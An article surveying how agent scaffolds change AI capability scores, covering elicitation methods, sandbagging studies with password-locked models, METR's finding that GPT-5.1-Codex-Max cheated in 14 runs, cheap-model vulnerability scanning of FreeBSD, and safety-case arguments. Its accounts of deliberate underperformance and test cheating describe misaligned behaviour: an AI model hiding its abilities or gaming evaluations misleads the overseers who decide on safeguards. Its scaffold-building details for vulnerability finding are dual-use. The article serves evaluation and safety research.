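Their separate measures suggest which parts of a scaffold newer models need less. The researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and most models handled this well, so they probably need less help recovering from ordinary tool errors. Newer models' stated confidence also matched their actual success noticeably better, and they broke fewer rules. But many models were still sensitive to a rewording of the same request. Across repeated runs, they tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. The researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, so much of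 this variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The consistency score described earlier may be part of the reason. It is 0.64 for a model that solves a task 10% of the time and zero for one that solves it half the time, so a model can become less consistent as it becomes more capable. This makes the slow progress in consistency less discouraging, but a good check and a retry would also help most when a model succeeds half the time.

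Even the best models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 such prompts, arranged in families of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Much of this drop comes from having to be right several times, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time.

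The same five models always got at least one of four attempts right. The difference between how often a model succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time indicates how much a perfect check with retries could add. This difference ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least consistent. The potential gain therefore shrinks as models become more reliable, partly because scores can't exceed 100%. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Extra reasoning helped much less on these questions than on text, and ordinary software has no simple way to check the count.

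## What scaffold effects mean for capability evaluations

On the memo task in *LongHarness Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% without a scaffold and 100% with mini-SWE-agent, so testing it without a scaffold would have badly underestimated it. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, since a better scaffold could raise it. Evaluators measure S(m, h) for one or a few scaffolds, but assessing danger requires knowing the highest value anyone could reach. The difference between the measured score and that highest value is the elicitation gap.

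Scores can also be too high, because a model may have memorised an answer or found a way to cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged that the model had cheated in 14 runs. Counting those runs as failures cut the model's 50% time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Once an evaluator has removed such cases, success in any scaffold is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a model that fails in the scaffolds tested might succeed in one the evaluator didn't try. METR therefore treats its published horizons as lower bounds. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest.

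### Comparing models and ruling out danger

Evaluators who want to rank models should run them all in the same scaffold, because otherwise a model may score higher only because its scaffold is better. To rule out a dangerous ability, they need the strongest scaffold they can obtain for each model, because someone misusing the model has no reason to stay with the standard scaffold.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. For ranking the six models, 45.9% is the right figure, since the other five were not tested in Claude Code. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill, 55.4% would be the figure to use, and it would still be only a lower bound on the model's capability.

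A fixed scaffold suits some models better than others, as the reversals between OpenHands and PI showed. A best-scaffold score depends instead on how hard the evaluator tried, so a developer that makes little effort will get a low score that looks reassuring.

### Hacking benchmarks

Some of the clearest cases of underestimation come from computer security. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level challenges in which the contestant must find a hidden string, called a flag. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them, and Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 that DeepMind used. Later that year, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported that its agents solved 81 of 85 usable challenges, or 95%. The team, from the research group Palisade, used well-known techniques such as having the model reason before each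 action, adding a planning step and installing common software in advance.

That comparison mixes different models, but the study also tested one model, GPT-4o, in both kinds of scaffold. In a scaffold modelled on the original, it solved 30% of the challenges with one attempt at each and 50% with ten. In the improved scaffold, it solved 92% with five attempts. Extra attempts explain about 20 points of the rise, and the scaffold roughly 40 more. Removing any single improvement from the full agent lowered its score by three to ten points. The largest drop came from removing the structured format that kept commands and answers valid; invalid output is the kind of mechanical fault that Forge repairs. Memorisation may have helped, since agents occasionally submitted the flag of a different challenge, but any memorised material was available to GPT-4o in both scaffolds.

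*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites a similar case. Meta had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two categories of its own security benchmark, and a Google team raised them to 100% and 76% by modifying the agent.

Palisade then paid outsiders to do the elicitation through a March 2025 contest with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. It set the difficulty so that its own earlier agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to develop, another took 17, and a third was Claude Code with a suitable prompt.

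In a harder contest the following week, the agent that took 500 hours to build solved 20 of 62 challenges and the Claude Code entry solved five. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. The first contest was too easy to reveal the missing function.

### Gains from training

Scaffold work does not always add so much. METR (2024) ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. In a basic scaffold, the raw model solved 5%, and the version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools solved 30%. When METR gave the scaffold better tools and a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions, the score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than the basic one.

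An eight-point gain is much smaller than Palisade's 40, probably largely because the baselines differed. Palisade's starting scaffold showed the model only its last five actions, cut each result to 500 characters and stopped after ten steps. METR started from a simple scaffold that worked. It also chose tasks that agents of this strength could sometimes solve, which tends to exaggerate differences, and spent only a day or two on the raw model. Its results still suggest that an evaluator should train a model to act as an agent before drawing conclusions from its failures.

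Training matters even more if a model hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created test cases by training a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's known score when unlocked.

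For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked model's ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked ability in others. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations but does need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, often worked too. It failed when the locked model almost never produced a right answer to reward.

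Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, because Anthropic had first trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem will grow if models become better at a task than the people and models available to demonstrate it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours of prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

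Training on one correct demonstration from the test itself restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It did not reveal which models were sandbagging, because it sometimes improved honest models too. An evaluator who only wants to measure capability does not need to know why a model's first score was low. However, demonstrations from other tasks did not work, so the evaluator must have at least one correct answer for the task being tested.

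Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability for its own reasons. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) have since trained test models that are much better at resisting prompting and some kinds of further training (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*).

### The lag in published evaluations

Under-elicitation also affects what the public reads about AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields, including 4,766 with full text available. It compared the best model in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150.

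The median paper was 10.45 index points behind, and this deficit grew by about four points a year. For comparison, 10.45 points is roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The size of the deficit is uncertain because only 18% of the full-text papers included a test date. For the rest, the audit used a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model on the index, the median deficit was 3.5 points.

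This gap reflects which models researchers chose, not how well they elicited the models' capabilities. The audit's figures on reporting are more relevant to scaffolds. Of the full-text papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to them. About 21% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on, and about 1% reported every setting that applied. Yet roughly half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A reader who learns from such an abstract that AI fails at a task usually cannot find out whether the model had tools or had reasoning turned on.

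### Rules and company practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, whose rules for these models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later.

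According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's Appendix 3.2 requires signatory companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Examples include adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computation allowed, and fine-tuning the model. Using the same scaffold for every model would probably not meet these requirements.

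Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide when stronger safeguards are necessary, as Taylor and colleagues note. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. If the model was above them, Anthropic first had to put stronger safeguards in place. Underestimating a model's capabilities could therefore lead directly to weaker protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is organised largely around risk reports and provides for external review of them.

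The companies' elicitation methods go beyond prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that all three planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied the token limit on security tasks and reported pass@5 on some tasks related to weapons of mass destruction. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this. Outside evaluators depend on such statements because a developer may have a better scaffold that it has not released.

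Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples from the test itself to remove possible sandbagging. Their method deals with abilities the model already has and does not measure what better tools would add, so an evaluator also has to try several scaffolds.

### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that test a dangerous skill. The results below are invented, but most of the procedure comes from METR's (2024) guidelines for evaluators.

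The evaluators set aside 40 tasks for development and 60 for the final test. They prepare three scaffolds: a minimal public one used for every model, the developer's commercial product, and one that they tune on the development tasks. Testing only with the product could underestimate the model's capability. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, though the two sets of tasks differed slightly.

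The tuned scaffold does best on the development tasks, so the evaluators name it the best scaffold before they see any test results. If they chose afterward, they might pick a scaffold that had only been lucky on the test. They run each test task four times in each scaffold, for 240 runs per scaffold. The model succeeds in 72 runs (30%) in the minimal scaffold, 84 (35%) in the product and 108 (45%) in the tuned scaffold. Because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, the evaluators calculate the margin of error by resampling whole tasks.

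Next they check whether the limit of eight million tokens per run was large enough, using logs that record when each success came.

| Token budget per run | Successful runs out of 240 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 48 | 20% |
| 1 million | 72 | 30% |
| 2 million | 91 | 38% |
| 4 million | 103 | 43% |
| 8 million | 108 | 45% |

The first doubling added ten points and the last added two, so a larger budget would probably add little in this scaffold. METR draws its curves in much the same way, counting every run still unfinished at a given budget as a failure. This method could mislead if the agent knew its budget, because it might have worked faster under a smaller one.

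The evaluators now read the 132 failed runs in the tuned scaffold and sort them:

- Thirty-six are mechanical. The model refused, broke a simple format or gave up with most of its budget left, or a tool crashed. METR calls these failures spurious, and evaluators should correct them even in the final test.
- Eighty-four are substantive, such as wrong reasoning about a technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce these on the development tasks but leave them alone in the final test.
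- Twelve are tradeoffs, where a fix would help on this task and might hurt on others. One agent, for example, checked every step so carefully that it ran out of tokens. Evaluators may either correct these or try to fix them during development and accept what remains.

They repair the 36 mechanical failures and run them again. Eighteen now succeed, which raises the total to 126 runs, or 52.5%. METR's guidelines would also let them count all 36 as successes, for a more cautious 60%. Either correction pushes the score upward, because nobody looks for successes that came from luck. This upward push is acceptable when the aim is to rule out danger, but a comparison between models needs the same corrections for each model. For example, when METR left out seven flawed tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose by about 28% and GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between them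 did not change.

The final report gives both scores.

| | Fixed minimal scaffold | Best scaffold, after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 30% | 52.5% |
| Tasks solved at least once in four runs | 27 of 60 (45%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Tasks solved in all four runs | 10 of 60 (17%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |

If the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can solve half of the tasks at least once, testing only in the fixed scaffold would have led to the wrong decision. The fixed-scaffold column is still the one to use for comparing the model with others. If a rival scored 36% in the same scaffold, its six-point lead could easily be due to chance, since there are only 60 tasks.

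METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggests having a second team try to improve it. Evaluators can test the procedure on a password-locked model, whose true ability is known. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its categories of failure as informed guesses.

### One success or consistent success

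Which row of the table to use depends on how a failure would affect the misuser. The chance of at least one success in many attempts is the right measure when attempts take few resources, failures have no consequences and the misuser can recognise a success. Even an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

The picture changes if failures attract attention. Let p be the chance of success on each attempt and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole effort, for example because someone notices it. With unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

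p / [p + (1 − p)d].

With p = 0.05 and d = 0.2, this is 21%. Reporting only the 92% would greatly overstate the danger, while the 5% alone would understate it.

Consistent success is the right measure when a plan has many steps that all have to work. METR judged it very unlikely that OpenAI's models could soon obtain and defend the computing resources to operate independently of people, partly because the models would need to be much more reliable at complex operations that others were trying to stop. The same measure applies to a company that wants to rely on a model for defence, because a model that succeeded only occasionally would leave most attacks unanswered.

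### How much elicitation is enough

Evaluators trying to elicit a model's maximum capability seem to have no clear stopping point, because someone can always try another prompt or build another scaffold. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since an undiscovered prompt might reveal it. But they exclude prompts that supply the ability. A model that can translate French only when the prompt includes a French–English dictionary does not know French. For an evaluation of danger, it then matters whether a misuser would have the information that such a prompt supplies.

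A plateau gives evaluators a practical reason to stop. Under METR's guidelines, they can stop tuning once they have fixed the mechanical failures and either dealt with every major type of failure or fixed the five most important causes and found new ones appearing. Scores that stop rising with more tokens are a similar signal, but evaluators have to check for this again with each new model. In METR's study of GPT-4, scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was still making modest gains beyond five million, and METR allowed it 32 million, though the different set-ups make these figures only roughly comparable. A plateau also applies only to the scaffold that produced it. Palisade's Claude Code entry lacked a way to work with other machines, and more tokens would not have fixed that.

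If scores are still rising when the money runs out, evaluators can report the budget and how fast scores were rising as they spent it. Another team can test the claim that "the model solved 45% of tasks with eight million tokens per run, after 200 hours of work on the scaffold," but it can't test the claim that "the model cannot do this."

Evaluators should base their budget on what potential misusers could do, as the Code's reference to them implies. A lone user who reaches the model through a company's website can write prompts and build a scaffold but may have no way to retrain the model. A group that has stolen the weights can also retrain it. Palisade's contest suggests a minimum budget even for the lone user, since one entrant needed only 17 hours to build an agent that solved 19 of 20 challenges. Misusers can also use better scaffolds that others publish after the evaluation, so the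 evaluators' budget should exceed what a misuser could match on the day of release, or the developer should add a safety margin to the score.

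## Small models with strong scaffolds in cybersecurity

An attacker who can't get access to a leading model could download a small one and build a strong scaffold around it. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. If most of an agent's reliability comes from scaffolding, small public models may already be dangerous. Restricting the strongest models gives defenders time to prepare if the reliability comes mostly from the model instead.

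Software security offers a fairly direct test. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations, citing the model's offensive abilities. The company showcased vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) that the model had found in widely used software, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Other groups then tried to find the same flaws with cheaper models.

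### One function, eight models

For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight inexpensive models the single function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with a short explanation of where its input came from. Each model received one prompt and had no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered it completely, another recovered it partly, and a third classified the code as secure.

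A reader then pointed out that one of these models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after it had been repaired. Fort ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and repaired versions.

| Model | Flawed code, correct runs | Repaired code, correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
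| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A program that always answered "vulnerable" would match the last three models exactly. Their explanations of the original flaw were mostly sound, but their verdicts alone would not help anyone search for unknown flaws.

Fort concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model." AISLE, the company Fort founded, has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it runs its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Fort takes the false alarms as further support, since the rest of the system has to filter them out. But Fort acknowledges that these were not end-to-end tests of discovery and do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

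### What isolating the code contributes

The obvious objection is that someone who already knew about the flaw had picked out the function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much picking out the function helps. Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, gave five models either the whole file containing each flaw or only the relevant function, and ran each combination eight times with a simple prompt. The table shows the number of runs in which the model's main finding described at least part of how the flaw works.

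| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

Semgrep's counts for DeepSeek and Qwen disagree in places, but not by enough to change the pattern. Across all five models, isolating the function raised the total from 2 to 24 of 40 runs for FreeBSD and from 1 to 32 for OpenBSD. No model gave a completely correct account when given a whole file. Opus came close on FreeBSD, naming the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else.

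Some of the improvement is automatic, because a model that sees only one function can't attribute the flaw to another. Even so, these were mostly large commercial models, and they nearly always failed until someone narrowed the search. Semgrep did not test Mythos, so the experiment does not show how much of Anthropic's result came from a better model. Anthropic's scaffold also narrowed the search by ranking files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and it let the model run the software to test for suspected flaws.

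A scaffold therefore has to narrow the search without knowing in advance where the flaw is. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 source files. Choosing one function by hand fails the attribution test described earlier, because a person would have to choose again for every new flaw. A scaffold can instead split all the code into small pieces and have the model examine each one, but then false alarms become the main difficulty.

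Suppose that 20 of the 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and that a scanner catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (these rates are invented). It would report 14 real flaws and about 350 false ones, so only 4% of its reports would be correct. Catching every flaw would raise this to 5%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 29%. Someone with a small model should therefore put most of the engineering into reducing false alarms.

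### Scanning everything with a cheap model

A week after the announcement, Fort tried this approach in *System Over Model*. The scaffold is a single program that sends every file through three stages, so the model never decides which files to search for flaws. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, searches the file for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times. During the review, it can search the rest of the code.

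Six models detected the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the file containing it, and correctly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired version. For the three models that had also taken the earlier single-function test, correct detections fell from nine of nine to six of nine, while correct results on repaired code rose from five of nine to eight of nine. The scaffold led to fewer detections but far fewer false alarms, which is a good tradeoff in a large search.

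GPT-5.4's results can be roughly compared with those from Semgrep's experiment, because both studies gave the model the same whole file. GPT-5.4 found at least part of the flaw in two of eight runs with Semgrep's simple prompt and in all three runs with Fort's scaffold. The difference fits AISLE's claim, though three runs is a small sample.

However, Fort had tuned the scaffold's prompts to the family of programming errors that includes the FreeBSD flaw, so part of the knowledge came from the designer. Of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL, the scaffold reliably detected only a handful. Fort tested one of the best-covered flaws more closely. The full GPT-5.4 succeeded in three of three runs, and its two smaller versions each succeeded in one of three.

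Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with the smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano. Hundreds of findings passed the scaffold's own review. Fort took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and checked them by hand with help from coding assistants. Several were real and previously unreported, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. All the experiments cost less than $100 in total. This is the best evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws, though people and other AI tools did the final filtering.

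An outside test gives a better idea of the false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran the same scaffold on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both missed the showcased flaw on the first run. On repeated runs, Gemma 4 31B found it all 17 times it scanned the relevant file, and GPT-OSS-20B kept it in review 11 times out of 14.

The false alarms persisted on a rerun. Gemma's first run reported 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect. The blogger then added a stage in which the same model had to determine whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code. This cut the 30 findings to five, which still needed checking by hand. When given the showcased flaw separately, the new stage kept it in all five trials.

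Mythos Preview in Anthropic's scaffold appears to do much better. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms reviewed 1,900 of its 23,019 candidate flaws and judged 90.8% of those real. Nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed the rest, and the reviewed flaws may not be typical. Since both the model and the scaffold differ from clearbluejar's, we can't say how much of the gap comes from the model.

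### When both the model and the scaffold vary

Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold that splits files into chunks. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Opus had missed this flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so chunking seems to explain its success, but the same scaffold did not help GPT-5.4. This is another case in which the scaffold's effect depended on the model.

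A larger comparison had a similar result. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested systems on four codebases with 144 confirmed flaws, all of a type that lets one user access another user's data. It reports precision, the share of findings that are real, and recall, the share of the 144 flaws that a system finds.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
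| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Mythos, in Anthropic's security product | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 88.9% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds, and with the worst one it found fewer flaws than Mythos. Semgrep concludes that the scaffold matters more than the model. But recall varied almost as much, 5.7-fold, across models given only the standard prompt. Semgrep excluded its own scaffold from the main ranking because that scaffold is one of its products.

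The low score for Mythos is not good evidence that open-weight models have overtaken it. Anthropic's product looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a different method to match the product's findings to the known flaws. GLM also led by only about three flaws out of 144.

### Improving an agent for under $36

Security specialists built these scaffolds. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much someone could improve a hacking agent with a little computation and no outside expertise. They started with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model in an existing scaffold. It succeeded 58% of the time on a single attempt at 36 held-out challenges from InterCode-CTF, the high-school hacking contest described earlier.

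They then tested five kinds of improvement: more attempts, longer attempts, automatic revision of the prompt after a failure, automatic redesign of the scaffold's workflow, and training the model on its own successful runs. Each got eight hours on a high-end GPU, which cost less than $36. The best result was a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline, which implies a success rate of at least 81%. Revising the prompt after failures worked best.

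Part of this gain comes from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which requires a target that the agent can reset, such as its own copy of a program. Many real targets can't be reset, because they lock accounts or block an address after repeated failures. The attacker then has only one attempt and has to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found produced smaller gains for the same money.

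The study shows that a fixed score for a small model can quickly become outdated, but not that the small model caught up with a large one. The challenges were also easy by current standards. GPT-4o had already solved 92% of nearly the same set within five attempts using Palisade's improved scaffold.

### Attacks on whole networks

Anthropic's figures suggest that the model matters much more for exploiting a flaw than for finding one. On the same set of Firefox flaws, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These are the developer's own results for a model it was promoting. But Fort, who argues for the importance of the scaffold, also suggests that exploitation may be where the model starts to matter more. The cheap models in AISLE's tests could discuss how someone might exploit the flaw, but none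 built or ran anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on complete attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

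AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth run stopped by an infrastructure fault. A result of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between that result and GPT-5.6 Sol's zero successes.

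The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The success rates would probably be lower against a defended company. But if GPT-5.6 Sol ran under the same conditions, those conditions can't explain why it always failed. The testing company Irregular found a smaller jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its own challenges, which use real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and that neither model solved any in the top tier.

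These comparisons all involve large commercial models. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best evidence is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it and compared their release dates. The open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

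The gap was wider on long attacks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, but nearly seven months behind on the ranges. In The Last Ones, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open-weight models are not always small, so the smallest models are presumably further behind.

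### Where small models match large ones

| Stage | Small or cheap models with a scaffold |
|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in a chosen function | Match large models on the FreeBSD flaw, uneven on the OpenBSD one |
| Rejecting sound code | Often poor alone, much better with extra review stages |
| Searching a whole codebase | Find some new flaws, with people and other tools checking the results |
| Turning a flaw into a working attack | Not shown |
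| Attacking a whole network unaided | Not shown |

Compounding errors probably explain much of this divide. In a search, each file is checked separately, so a mistake on one does not affect the others, and the scaffold can repeat or review any check. In a network attack, one uncorrected mistake can end the run, so an agent with 95% accuracy per step would complete all 32 steps of a range like The Last Ones only 19% of the time. Retries also help less against a live network because the agent can't reset it after a failed attempt.

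These studies don't rule out that a small model with a strong scaffold could carry out a long attack, because none of them put a small model in a scaffold built for such an attack and measured how far it got. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and Fort tested the small models on exploitation without tools.

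## What scaffold effects mean for safety cases

No published study has shown a small model attacking a whole network unaided, but a developer that wants to release a small model needs a better reason to believe nobody will get it to do so. A safety case sets out that reason in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", and traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers maintain the document from the start of development until they retire the system.

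*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds on four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguished the same year. An inability argument is that the system cannot do the harmful thing even with no safeguards. A control argument is that it cannot do so given the safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do it but consistently won't, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. The inability argument is the simplest, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it, often without stating it explicitly.

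### The steps of an inability argument

Goemans and colleagues work through an example from cybersecurity. With a margin added at the fifth step, the argument runs as follows:

1. **The harm.** The developer describes an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical novice who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. It starts with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
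2. **The abilities.** This attack requires finding vulnerabilities and turning them into working exploits.
3. **Proxy tasks.** Hacking challenges stand in for the real abilities. Expert opinion or trials with people have to show that failure on the challenges predicts failure in practice.
4. **Elicited scores.** Evaluators measure the best performance they can get, either from the model alone or from people working with it.
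5. **The threshold.** A novice with the model must not perform as well as someone one level up, whom the template calls a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer can set its limit below that level, which leaves a margin for ability the tests missed.
6. **The conclusion.** If every score stays under the limit, the model poses no unacceptable risk by this route. The developer repeats the argument for other routes and then has to defend the list as complete.

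*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the same argument with capability "red lines" instead of the comparison with an apprentice.

The argument is most open to challenge between the third and fourth steps, where the developer replaces a claim about the world (the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities) with a claim about a test (the model fails these challenges). This substitution, as Goemans and colleagues call it, is valid only if the tasks and test conditions, including the scaffold, represent real use. Their template also has a place for defeaters, reasons the evidence might not support a claim. A better scaffold than the evaluators' is a possible defeater for every score in the fourth step.

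### Scaffolds the developer never tested

An inability argument has to hold for every scaffold that anyone might put around the model while it is available, but the evidence comes from the few that evaluators tried. The evaluators may have done too little elicitation, and even if they did it well, someone may publish a better scaffold a year later. GPT-4o's score on high-school hacking challenges rose from 30% to 92% with a better scaffold and a few more attempts, without any change to its weights.

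Safety cases are also harder to make when customers build the scaffold. A developer can build limits into its own product, but a customer who calls the model directly writes the agent loop, chooses the tools and decides how many retries to allow. The developer sees the customer's requests but not the software that sends them.

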